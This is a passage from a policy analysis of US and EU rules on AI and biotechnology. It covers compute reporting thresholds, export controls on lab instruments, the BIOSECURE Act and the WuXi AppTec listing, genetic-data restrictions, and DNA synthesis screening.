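The US and EU both use compute to decide which developers must report, but critics say compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to last.

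One reason is that developers keep finding more efficient methods. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, a result that took 10^25 operations in December 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 three years later. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one. Even DeepSeek-V3 fell well below both thresholds.

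Companies can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers. OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model built on this idea, on 12 September 2024, the day after BIS published its proposal. Neither threshold counts the computing power a model uses to answer users.

The main argument for compute thresholds is that compute is the only useful measure available before training. A developer has to plan how many chips it needs and for how long, so it knows the figure in advance, and a cloud company can check it. Capabilities can't be tested until the model exists, and even then testers may miss abilities that users find later. A high compute threshold also spares small companies and universities any paperwork. AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler concluded in 2024 that compute is the best first filter for models that deserve a closer look,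 but that regulators should not use it alone to decide what a developer must do.

This reply is convincing for reporting duties. If the threshold covers a harmless model, its developer loses some hours on forms, whereas an investor who faces a ban may lose the whole deal. Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error, and the EU design handles it better because the Commission can designate individual models below 10^25 operations. BIS could only have changed the threshold for everyone.

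Deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold is harder. BIS expected updates to limit the number of companies that would have to report, which implies raising the threshold as models grow. That makes sense if the government wants to follow the few most advanced developers. If it wants to know about every model that could help with a particular kind of attack, it would have to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, and would soon be collecting reports from hundreds of companies. A single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long, and neither Biden's order nor the AI Act specifies which takes priority.

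## US controls on biotechnology equipment, suppliers and genetic data

The United States dropped its reporting duty for AI developers in January 2025 but kept the binding biotechnology controls it was writing around the same time. BIS restricted two kinds of laboratory instrument on 16 January 2025, and the Justice Department's rule on Americans' genetic data took effect that April. In December 2025 Congress passed the BIOSECURE Act, which will stop federal money from going to certain Chinese suppliers. All three build on much older controls on pathogens and the equipment for growing them.

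### Pathogens, toxins and fermenters

Western governments set up the Australia Group after UN investigators confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons, some of them made with materials bought from Western companies. The group began to cover biological weapons in the early 1990s. Its members, which do not include China, agree on common lists of controlled items by consensus, write them into their own laws, and consult each other before allowing a sale that another member has refused.

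The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) copies the Australia Group's control lists into the Commerce Control List. An American laboratory needs a licence to send a listed virus, or certain genetic material from listed pathogens, to any foreign country, even Canada. Equipment is easier to export. A large fermenter needs a licence for China but not for Germany, because Germany belongs to the Australia Group.

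Medical products are mostly exempt from these controls. For example, a company needs a licence to export pure botulinum toxin, but it can ship Botox, which contains a tiny amount of the toxin, to most countries without one. The lists also apply only to exports, so they do not stop anyone in the United States from ordering synthetic DNA. The government tried to address those orders separately through screening.

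The Australia Group lists are meant to keep biological weapons from governments and terrorists, and were never intended to slow a rival's biotechnology industry. Until 2025, a Chinese company with no link to a weapons programme could buy almost any American laboratory instrument.

### The instrument rule of January 2025

In their annual threat assessment for 2024, the American intelligence agencies warned that AI and biotechnology together could lead to the rapid development of new threats. BIS quoted the warning in the Federal Register (2025) when it published a rule on laboratory equipment, four days before President Biden left office. The rule created a new entry on the control list, 3A069, for two kinds of instrument:

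- flow cytometers and cell sorters that have at least 26 detectors or channels, or are "specially designed" for spectral analysis
- liquid chromatography mass spectrometers "specially designed" for top-down proteomics.

A flow cytometer measures cells one at a time. A scientist stains the cells with antibodies that carry fluorescent dyes, each antibody attaching to a different protein. The cells then pass in single file through laser beams, which make the dyes glow, and detectors record the light. In a conventional machine, each detector measures one band of colour, so the number of detectors limits how many proteins the scientist can measure at once. A spectral machine records the whole spectrum of light from each cell, and software calculates each dye's share. A cell sorter can also separate the cells by type. A machine with 26 detectors that examines 10,000 cells a second produces more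 than 900 million measurements an hour.

Liquid chromatography separates a mixture so that only a few kinds of molecules enter the mass spectrometer at a time, and the spectrometer then weighs them. Proteomics is the study of all the proteins in a cell or organism. Scientists usually cut the proteins into fragments, weigh the fragments and use software to infer which proteins they came from. In top-down proteomics, they weigh the proteins whole. This is harder, but it shows which chemical changes occur together on the same protein, information that scientists lose when they cut it up.

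The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was mainly concerned about the data that cytometers produce. It wrote in its press release that they let scientists "rapidly produce large, high-information biological datasets" (BIS, 2025). According to the rule, countries of concern could use such data to train AI systems for military purposes. BIS's examples were improving soldiers' performance, connecting brains to machines, making new materials and "possibly biological weapons".

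These machines do produce data suitable for training AI, but the rest of the argument is weaker. BIS named no military programme that depended on either instrument, and well-known biological design tools were trained mostly on public data. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, was trained on about 170,000 structures from a public database. The controls may matter more for future models, because public databases have far less data on intact proteins and their chemical changes.

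The rule only partly fits the common reading of the period. A binding control on biotechnology is unexpected under that reading, but BIS justified this one largely by what AI could do with the results.

### Who can buy the instruments

WilmerHale's *BIS Increases Export Controls on Key Biotech Equipment* (2025) explains that BIS moved the instruments to the new entry from an older one, 3A999. Under the old entry, exporters needed a licence only for Iraq, Pakistan and North Korea. The new policy depends on the destination:

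| Destination | Treatment of a listed instrument |
|---|---|
| Most US allies, such as Germany and Japan | No licence |
| Many other countries, such as Brazil and Singapore | Licence required in principle, but a standing exception lets exporters ship without applying |
| Some riskier destinations, such as Pakistan and Lebanon | Licence, which BIS considers case by case |
| China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea and some others | Licence, which BIS refuses by default |

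A related entry, 3E069, covers the know-how for developing or producing the instruments, including when a manufacturer shares it with a Chinese engineer in the United States.

The rule excludes instruments that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised as medical devices, or has exempted from authorisation, if they are on the agency's device register. A hospital in Shanghai can therefore still buy an authorised cytometer to diagnose leukaemia. The exclusion does not cover research machines, even if a university uses them to study the same disease. Hospital machines usually measure fewer than 15 colours, so most would have fallen below the threshold without the exclusion.

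BIS expected the rule to add about 1,170 licences a year, equal to about 3.5% of the applications it reviewed in 2019. That is a large share for two kinds of laboratory instrument. BIS estimated the extra paperwork at about 580 hours a year, or just under half an hour per application. It did not estimate lost sales, which are likely to cost manufacturers much more than the paperwork.

The listing also affects foreign investment in the manufacturers. Under CFIUS's rules, a foreign buyer must generally file before taking control of, or acquiring certain rights in, an American company that makes a critical technology that would need a licence for the buyer's country. Items controlled for regional stability count as critical technology, and BIS gave regional stability as one of its reasons for the new entry. A Chinese company buying an American maker of listed cytometers must therefore file at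 least 30 days before completing the deal. A buyer from Singapore normally has to file too, because CFIUS ignores most licence exceptions, but a German buyer does not have to file on this ground.

BIS issued the measure as an interim final rule, so it took effect at once and BIS invited comments afterwards, until 17 March 2025. BIS does not appear to have changed, finalised or withdrawn the rule since, so it remains binding in December 2026. President Trump revoked the 2022 biotechnology order that BIS had cited as background, but this did not affect the rule because its legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

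### From five named companies to a government list

In 2013 BGI, a genetics company in Shenzhen, bought the Californian sequencing company Complete Genomics after CFIUS cleared the deal. US officials later became warier. A Reuters investigation in 2021 found that BGI had developed its prenatal test with Chinese military hospitals and used the samples for wider research. BGI denied giving data to the authorities for national security purposes.

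Two Republicans and three Democrats sponsored *To prohibit contracting with certain biotechnology providers, and for other purposes*, one of the first House versions of the BIOSECURE Act. The version the House passed on 9 September 2024, by 306 votes to 81, named five companies. BGI, its affiliate MGI and Complete Genomics make sequencing equipment or read DNA for customers. WuXi AppTec and WuXi Biologics do research and manufacturing for drug companies.

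Jim McGovern, a Massachusetts Democrat whose district was to get a WuXi Biologics factory, objected that Congress was singling out companies without a fair process. The Senate did not vote on the bill, and Congress left it out of the annual defence law that December.

Congress passed a revised version a year later, in the same defence law as the COINS Act, and President Trump signed it on 18 December 2025. Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the core of the bill stayed the same in every version, but the final act names no companies. According to Arnold & Porter's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law in the United States* (2025), the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) must publish a list of "biotechnology companies of concern". A company can get on the list in two main ways:

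- The Pentagon has put it on its list of Chinese military companies, and OMB finds that it is involved in biotechnology equipment or services.
- OMB finds that it is involved in biotechnology, that a foreign adversary's government controls it or directs its work, and that it threatens US national security, for instance by passing genetic data to that government.

OMB can also list the parents, subsidiaries and affiliates of these companies. A company listed in the second way can contest the decision before OMB makes it public.

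The act stops federal agencies from buying biotechnology equipment or services from listed companies, from contracting with anyone who uses them to perform the contract, and from letting recipients spend federal grants or loans on them. It does not otherwise ban trade with those companies.

A US drug company that pays a listed Chinese company to make its cancer drug could still sell the drug to private hospitals, but it would need another manufacturer to supply the government's hospitals for veterans. A university could not use a federal research grant to buy a listed company's DNA sequencer, though it could buy one with its own money. Congress also ensured that the act would not require Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, to stop paying for a manufacturer's drugs.

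The restrictions take effect slowly. Greenberg Traurig's *BIOSECURE Act Update* gives the latest dates that the act allows:

| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2026 | OMB publishes its first list |
| June 2027 | OMB issues guidance |
| June 2028 | Regulators amend the government's purchasing rules |
| August to September 2028 | The bans take effect, after 60 days for companies on the Pentagon's list and 90 days for others |
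| June 2033 | Protection for older contracts ends |

OMB does not appear to have published its list by early December 2026. If every step takes as long as the act allows, the transition will end nearly nine years after the House vote.

Latham & Watkins' *BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law Limiting Grants With Biotechnology Companies of Concern* explains that the five-year protection for older contracts excludes those with companies that were on the Pentagon's list on 18 December 2025, including BGI and MGI. DLA Piper (2026) warns that companies added later might also lose this protection if they are still on the Pentagon's list when the purchasing rules change, while Greenberg Traurig thinks they would keep it. OMB's guidance may settle whether customers of those companies would have five years or two months to replace them.

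### The WuXi AppTec case

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added WuXi AppTec, Complete Genomics and the sequencing company Novogene to its list of Chinese military companies. *WuXi AppTec Added to DOW's 1260H List* (Werner, Wong and colleagues, 2026) counts 188 companies on the new list, while Greenberg Traurig puts the total at about 200.

WuXi AppTec sued three days later. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) shows how closely the company is tied to American medicine. Its more than 1,000 U.S. customers provided about 70% of its revenue in 2025, compared with 15% from China. The company employs about 450 people in the United States and is building a factory in Delaware for around $600 million. Its chairman and controlling shareholder is an American citizen.

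In a one-sentence public justification, the Pentagon said that the Chinese state indirectly owned part of WuXi AppTec and that the company was indirectly affiliated with the army and the defence industry's regulator. A more detailed internal report said that a fund linked to a state aircraft maker owned 5.32% of the company. It also cited several studies that WuXi AppTec had allegedly carried out with universities under the defence regulator or with a military hospital.

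The Pentagon's evidence for the listing was flawed. According to Greenberg Traurig, the 5.32% was the share of the fund's own money invested in WuXi AppTec. The fund's stake in the company was closer to 0.001%, so the Pentagon had overstated it by a factor of about 5,000. Approvals for some of the studies named WuXi AppTec only as an outside laboratory. On 7 August the judge ordered the Pentagon to stop enforcing the listing while the case continues.

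The Pentagon removed WuXi AppTec from its list of Chinese military companies in November, according to Yicai Global's *US DOD Removes WuXi AppTec From ‘Chinese Military Company’ List* (2026). The removal followed a court injunction, but EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026) notes that the injunction is preliminary and that the Pentagon may list the company again if it explains the evidence accurately.

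A Pentagon listing is necessary only for the first route to a BIOSECURE listing, although the judge described it as a necessary step in general. Arnold & Porter's *National Security Controls and the Life Sciences Sector* (2026) points out that the US government can also list a company without a Pentagon listing if a foreign adversary's government controls it. OMB could therefore still name WuXi AppTec this month, but it would need evidence of government control or direction, and the Pentagon could not show even a meaningful shareholding.

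The case supports Congress's decision to leave company names out of the act. If Congress had named WuXi AppTec, the company could have challenged the law but would have found it much harder to make the government defend its evidence. The case also shows that a listing can harm a company before any ban applies. Customers and suppliers cancelled contracts within weeks, although the BIOSECURE restrictions were probably two years away.

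### Faster routes: Pentagon contracts and imports

Two other measures affect some of the same companies sooner. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from contracting with companies on its own list. From 30 June 2027 the ban will extend to goods and services that include a listed company's products anywhere in their supply chain, so military suppliers will have to check what their suppliers' suppliers buy.

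In October 2026 the US government banned imports from BGI Group, BGI Genomics and MGI Tech with one day's notice, according to *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations* (Tang, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security alleged that the companies used materials from Xinjiang or worked with its government to transfer forced labour. BGI denied this, and China's Ministry of Commerce called the ban "political manipulation".

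For new sequencing machines, the import ban achieves more than the BIOSECURE Act will, because it applies to private buyers as well as federal ones. The ban has no formal connection with biological risk or genetic data. It also covers only goods, so it would not stop an American company from paying BGI to analyse data in China. The Justice Department's data rule may prevent that.

### Genetic data

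Before 2025, the US government had limited powers to keep Americans' genetic data out of China. CFIUS could act if a Chinese company bought an American one that held the data. In 2019 it made iCarbonX, a Chinese company founded by a former head of BGI, give up its majority stake in PatientsLikeMe, a website where patients share information about their illnesses. But CFIUS could not have reviewed the sale if PatientsLikeMe had only sold iCarbonX a copy of its data.

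In an order of 28 February 2024, President Biden used the emergency powers law of 1977 to close this gap. The Justice Department issued its final rule on 27 December 2024, and the Trump administration let it take effect on 8 April 2025. It appears to still be in force. The countries of concern are China, including Hong Kong and Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The rule also covers companies at least half owned from those countries, and people who live there or work for such companies.

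The rule applies once the amount of data passes a threshold within 12 months:

| Data about Americans | Threshold: more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomes or parts of them | 100 people |
| Other "omic" data, on proteins, RNA or chemical marks on DNA | 1,000 people |
| Fingerprints, face scans and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |
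| Combinations of identifiers, such as names linked to device numbers | 100,000 people |

The threshold for genomes is a hundredth of that for health records. A genome identifies a person for life and reveals information about relatives who never agreed to share it. Removing names or encrypting the data does not exempt it from the rule, partly because someone could identify a genome's owner by comparing it with another sample.

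If an American start-up wants a laboratory in Shenzhen to analyse the genomes of 60 patients in May and another 60 in October, the Justice Department counts the two batches together. The total of 120 exceeds the threshold for genomic data, so the start-up may not send the second batch. The threshold for protein measurements is much higher, and 120 patients would fall far below it. Posting the patients' blood samples to Shenzhen for sequencing would not avoid the rule.

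The Justice Department treats genetic data more strictly than most other kinds. When data exceeds the threshold, an American company may give a Chinese contractor access to health records if it follows government security requirements, but not to genomic or other omic data, however secure its systems are. Penalties are the same as under the outbound investment rule.

The rule has large exemptions for medicine and research. They cover FDA-regulated clinical trials, data that a foreign regulator needs to approve a drug, and federally funded research. The rule also doesn't apply to genomes in open public databases.

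The rule does more to protect the people whose data it covers than to prevent the misuse of biology. It covers only human data, so a company may sell virus genomes to a Chinese laboratory in any quantity, although these would be more useful than human data for training an AI model to design viruses. The government worried that adversaries could use Americans' genetic data to develop AI or weapons, but its reasoning emphasized surveillance and blackmail at least as much.

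### Why biotechnology has fewer chokepoints than chips

The US chip controls work as well as they do because a few companies, such as ASML, make products that nobody else can. Biotechnology has few such suppliers.

The instruments in the January 2025 rule are hard for the US to control alone, partly because some are made abroad. American companies such as BD and Cytek make spectral cytometers, but so does Sony in Japan. In Bremen, Germany, the American companies Thermo Fisher and Bruker build some of the best mass spectrometers. A machine made in Germany needs a US licence for export to China only if it contains enough controlled American parts or if another US rule on foreign products applies. BIS listed complete instruments and the know-how for making them, but not ordinary parts such as lasers. No international group had agreed to the control, and the EU's 2025 list does not include these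 instruments. Chinese laboratories can keep using the machines they already own.

The United States has a dominant DNA sequencing company, Illumina, but this has given it little leverage. In March 2025, China barred Illumina from exporting sequencers to Chinese customers in retaliation for American tariffs. China could do this because a Chinese company, MGI, makes a competing product, whereas no Chinese company could have replaced ASML in chipmaking equipment.

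Defining what to control is also harder. BIS set a threshold of 26 detectors for cytometers, although that number marks no obvious boundary between civilian and military use. It found no comparable threshold for mass spectrometers and relied on what the maker had designed them for. Many high-end machines can weigh both whole proteins and fragments, so a seller may have to argue about which use a machine was designed for. Much of biotechnology also needs no rare equipment. For example, a laboratory can grow a cell line indefinitely from one vial or receive a gene sequence by email.

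Most customers for biotechnology are trying to treat patients, so a ban on a drug manufacturer can interrupt the supply of a medicine, whereas a ban on an AI chip delays a model. In 2024 the industry association BIO surveyed 124 American biotechnology companies and found that 79% had at least one contract or product with a China-based or Chinese-owned manufacturer. Respondents thought that changing manufacturers could take up to eight years. BIO's members had an interest in giving long estimates, but even Greenberg Traurig's shorter estimate for transferring production of a biological medicine is 12 to 24 months. The FDA must also approve a change of manufacturing site, which can delay a drug that is already under review.

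The United States increasingly depends on China for new drugs as well. Licensing by Chinese companies reached a record in 2026, according to *Record Chinese biotech out-licensing meets rising US scrutiny* (Li, 2026). The Treasury's proposed ban on biotechnology investment would not cover these licences, but China could restrict them. According to Greenberg Traurig, a Chinese order in force since July 2026 applies export controls and security reviews to Chinese companies' investments abroad, which could limit the transfer of know-how to American partners.

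*At BIO, tension over China biotech deal regulation looms* (Wu, 2026) reports that investors and executives at BIO's June 2026 convention worried that blanket bans on Chinese deals would hold back American entrepreneurs. Some analysts cited in *Chinese pharmaceutical firms' cost advantages trump Pentagon blacklist* (Zhang, 2026) thought the restrictions would have little effect, predicting that Western drug companies would keep working with Chinese companies because of their lower costs. The WuXi AppTec case suggests that this is only partly right. Customers left the listed company, but licensing from other Chinese companies continued to grow, so a listing can evidently hurt one supplier without reducing the industry's dependence on China.

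### The case for acting faster

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up to advise it, reported in April 2025 that China had made biotechnology a priority for 20 years and was close to overtaking the United States. It thought the US government had about three years to respond before the lead became very hard to recover. According to Bloomberg Law's *Biotech Eyed as Key National Security Capability in Defense Law* (2026), the commission calls biotechnology the "next battlefield" between the two countries and expects it, combined with AI, to change everything from defence to food and medicine.

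It proposed keeping certain Chinese suppliers out of government work, stopping China from obtaining sensitive biological data, and extending the outbound investment rules to biotechnologies that could threaten national security. It also proposed export controls on highly sophisticated instruments. But its main proposal was to spend at least $15 billion over five years on research, manufacturing and skilled workers, coordinated by a new White House office.

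The commission's best argument is that the United States should not wait for proof that dependence on Chinese biotechnology is dangerous. The United States restricted advanced chips while it and its allies still dominated the supply chain, and if it waits, it may no longer have a comparable position in biotechnology to defend. China's restrictions on rare earths in 2025 showed how quickly a country can exploit such dependence, and a shortage of medicines would be harder to endure than a shortage of the magnets made from rare earths.

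Restrictions do not create new suppliers by themselves. If American companies must leave a Chinese manufacturer before another has room for them, much of the harm would fall on patients. The BIOSECURE Act's long transition period reduces this risk, but the act provides no money for new factories. A quick export ban on biotechnology instruments also offers less benefit than one on chips did, because China can buy many instruments elsewhere and already makes some of its own.

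The commission is therefore more persuasive about investment than about controls. Factories take years to complete, so urgency is a good reason to start building them now. It is a much weaker reason to list companies on poor evidence, as the Pentagon did with WuXi AppTec, or to restrict instruments before getting Japan and Germany to do the same.

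## Rules for AI that could help someone misuse biology

Most of the US and EU rules made in 2023 and 2024 for AI models trained on biology, and for the synthetic DNA that turns a computer design into something physical, proved weak or short-lived. The common reading of the period implies that these rules should have been the strictest. The US reporting duty for biological models ended in January 2025. A US requirement to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders was due to start in April 2025, but nine days after the start date President Trump ordered a replacement, which will not take full effect until October 2027. The Treasury's ban on some investments in biological AI remains in force, but it applies only to Chinese companies. The EU requires developers of the most capable general models to deal with biological risk, but has no comparable duty for specialised biological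 tools.

### Two thresholds for biological models

President Biden's AI order of October 2023 (text published by GovInfo) required developers of models trained "using primarily biological sequence data" to report if training used more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. The duty was otherwise the same as for general models. It required developers to provide information but did not prescribe their conduct.

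According to National Law Review's *At Long Last, Final Rule for Outbound Investment Regulations Published* (2024), the Treasury's 2024 rule prohibits investment in a covered Chinese company that has trained an AI system mainly on biological sequence data using more than 10^24 operations. This limit is a tenth of the one for other AI systems. If training used between 10^23 and 10^24 operations, investors must report the deal, as they must for any AI system.

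Biden did not explain the provisional threshold of 10^23 operations. It was probably chosen to cover the next generation of models. Meta's ESM-2, the largest American protein model at the time, had taken between 7 and 8 × 10^22 operations to train, just under the threshold. The general threshold of 10^26 was likewise somewhat above the number used to train the largest language models of 2023.

The Treasury seems to have borrowed the biological category from Biden's order but set its own threshold. In the order, the biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, while in the investment ban it is only ten times lower. If officials had based these thresholds on a measurement of danger, the ratios would probably be much closer.

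### Three models under the thresholds

The table applies both thresholds to three large models. The last column assumes that a Chinese company covered by the Treasury's rule had trained the model, and that no other test applied.

| Model | Developer | Training compute | Above the order's 10^23? | American investment under the 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (2023) | BioMap and Tsinghua University, China | 6 × 10^23 | Yes | Notifiable |
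| ESM3, largest version (2024) | EvolutionaryScale, US | 1.07 × 10^24 | Yes | Prohibited |
| Evo 2, largest version (2025) | Arc Institute and partners, US | 2.2 × 10^24 | Yes | Prohibited |

xTrimoPGLM learned from protein sequences. It has 100 billion parameters and processed about a trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 operations. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, which covers nearly a hundred such models, also puts it at six times the reporting threshold. But its developers were Chinese, and the United States had no power to make them report.

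An investor could easily misclassify a model such as ESM3, which has 98 billion parameters and a training dataset of 771 billion distinct tokens. With those numbers, the formula gives 4.5 × 10^23 operations, which would make an investment notifiable. But EvolutionaryScale went through the data more than twice on average, and its paper reports 1.07 × 10^24 operations, 7% above the limit for a ban. An investor therefore has to ask how many tokens the model processed in training, including repeats.

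EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3 in June 2024, while Biden's order was in force, and said it had been in contact with the White House science office. Evo 2 came out in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. The model has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens of DNA. Its training compute was more than twenty times the order's reporting threshold, which no longer applied.

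BIS left biological models out of its proposal for regular reporting. In its September 2024 Federal Register notice, it proposed only the general threshold of 10^26 operations and wrote that biological models above 10^23 "will be addressed in a separate survey". ESM3 used about 1% of the general threshold. BIS does not appear to have issued the separate survey before Trump revoked the order, and the lower threshold for biology never became part of a regular reporting system.

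### Does compute predict risk in biological models?

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends training compute as a proxy for what AI models in general can do, but compute is a much weaker proxy for what biological models can do.

One problem with a threshold based on compute is that it mostly captures one type of biological AI model. Epoch AI distinguishes protein language models, such as ESM3, from specialised models that predict a particular property, such as a protein's shape. The largest language models use about ten times as much training compute as the largest specialised ones. AlphaFold 2, a specialised model, transformed its field but took roughly 3 × 10^21 operations to train, a thirtieth of the order's threshold.

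Even among models of that type, more compute doesn't always improve performance. ProteinGym is a set of tests that measures how well models predict the effects of mutations on proteins. Pascal Notin, one of its creators, reported in 2025 that protein language models stopped improving on it at somewhere between one and four billion parameters, and that larger ones often did worse. By that measure, the 100-billion-parameter xTrimoPGLM would be no more worrying than a model small enough to fall below every threshold.

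In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI models had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. Sixteen of roughly 300 designs worked in the laboratory. The work could lead to treatments for antibiotic-resistant infections, and it doesn't show that AI can design a virus that infects humans. But the researchers achieved this striking result with smaller models from the Evo family, trained with about 10^23 operations or less, which is at or below the lowest threshold in any of these rules.

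A compute threshold also classifies a model the same way regardless of what its developer left out of the training data. Evo 2's training data excludes viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. EvolutionaryScale removed viral sequences and those of certain dangerous organisms before training the small version of ESM3 that it released openly. Both precautions matter more to safety than a few percent of extra training.

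Regulators could instead judge each tool by what it can do. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, did this in 2025 for 57 leading biological AI tools. They placed 13 in the category needing the most urgent attention, and eight of those were fully open. Such a review takes time and expertise, and must be repeated as new tools appear. But a regulator with a few dozen important tools to watch could manage it, and could use a low compute threshold to learn about new ones. The threshold of 10^23 was defensible for that purpose. The Treasury's limit of 10^24, which the October 2026 proposal would drop, is harder to defend because it decides whether a deal is legal.

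### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Researchers commonly order DNA by sending a sequence online to a company that makes it. In DNA synthesis screening, the supplier compares the order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Screening applies when a digital design becomes physical, whether or not the customer used AI.

American suppliers began screening voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists showed that they could make poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the government published guidance later. No federal law required suppliers to use the software or follow the guidance.

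Biden addressed this gap in his AI order on the grounds that AI could substantially increase the risk of misuse of synthetic DNA and RNA. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* calls this choice surprising but takes it as a sign that the White House considered biological risk a major concern for AI safety. The order gave the White House science office 180 days to write a screening framework, and gave agencies that fund life sciences research another 180 days to make compliance with it a condition of funding.

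The science office published the framework on 29 April 2024. According to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency, recipients of federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework. The framework did not directly require suppliers to screen, but they had a commercial reason to comply because universities with federal grants are among their main customers. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* expected the condition to apply from 26 April 2025 to research funded by the National Science Foundation and the departments of Defense, Agriculture and Energy, among others.

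Suppliers would declare their own compliance and choose their own software. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, they were to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA, for sequences of concern. Changes planned for October 2026 would have reduced that length to 50 nucleotides and widened the definition of a sequence of concern.

On 5 May 2025 Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research, aimed mainly at experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. It also gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The office missed that deadline by 15 months, and until November 2026 researchers had no settled federal standard.

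### The screening policy of November 2026

The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a much stricter system in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

| | Framework of 2024 | Policy of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Recipients and subrecipients |
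| How a supplier qualifies | Declares its own compliance | Has orders checked by a screener that NIST, the federal standards agency, has verified |
| What it checks | Each stretch of 200 nucleotides, with a change to 50 planned | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Benchtop machines | Controls on their sale | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
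| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners also report them directly to federal authorities |
| Penalties | No dedicated system | Immediate loss of funding and up to five years' exclusion |

CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, and that suppliers must keep records for at least eight years. If one researcher breaks the rules, the government can hold it against the whole university, which gives universities a strong reason to control purchases centrally.

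From October 2027, a university laboratory with a federal grant must order genes from an approved supplier, but a start-up funded by venture capital can order the same genes from any company, including one that does not screen orders. The policy encourages suppliers to screen every order, but NTI points out that the policy has no means of enforcing this. Suppliers that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut those that do.

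Only Congress can fully close this gap. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would require screening by every company that sells to American customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) shows that a bipartisan House bill on the security of DNA synthesis, introduced on 31 August, is still in committee. NTI wants Congress to merge the Senate and House bills and pass the result early in its next term.

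Support for mandatory screening is unusually broad. Major American suppliers have endorsed a law that covers the whole market, because it would also bind their cheaper competitors. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), signed by life scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials, calls for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell in the United States. She also considers the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. For example, established suppliers could press for requirements that new competitors can't afford.

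Screening software also has to keep up with AI. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that suppliers' software missed some AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern. Before publishing, they worked with the software's developers on an update, and the improved tools detected about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. This is a good argument for NIST's role in the new policy, because the 2024 framework relied largely on suppliers to judge their own software, though NIST's duties depend on funding.

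### Requests for information and studies

On 11 October 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, asked the public for information on how to make chemical and biological AI models safe. It asked how developers tested their models for dangerous abilities, which safeguards worked, and how researchers could publish useful tools without making misuse easier. Responses were voluntary, and comments closed on 3 December, seven weeks before Biden left office.

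In January 2025 the institute published draft guidance on the misuse of general AI models, with an appendix on chemical and biological risks. The guidance was voluntary, and NIST does not appear to have finalised it. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The request led to no binding rule for biological models.

Biden's order had also commissioned studies. One, published by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine in March 2025, concluded that existing biological tools could help design simple structures such as individual molecules but not a new virus, partly because suitable data were lacking. It recommended that the government watch for new datasets that might change this. In 2024, the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, similarly found too little evidence to justify restricting general models whose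 weights anyone can download, and advised the government to build up its ability to monitor them.

These studies are useful only if officials act on later evidence. The National Academies identified data as a limit on what models could do, but no US rule requires developers to tell the government when they train on sensitive new biological data.

### The AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act mentions biological weapons only in its preamble, which lists them among the possible risks of the most capable general models. The Act's binding duties to assess and reduce risks do not specify how to handle biological risks.

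The code of practice of July 2025 fills in the detail. It names four risks that every signatory must assess for such a model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For biological misuse, a developer has to:

- decide in advance what level of risk it will accept
- test whether the model makes it much easier to develop or use a weapon, or increases the harm that someone could do
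- add safeguards and check that they work
- release the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable.

The developer reports all this to the Commission's AI Office. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties bind companies whether or not they sign, so the EU's approach is a rule of conduct. Of the period's measures, it comes closest to the common reading, since it limits what developers may release because AI could help someone planning a biological attack.

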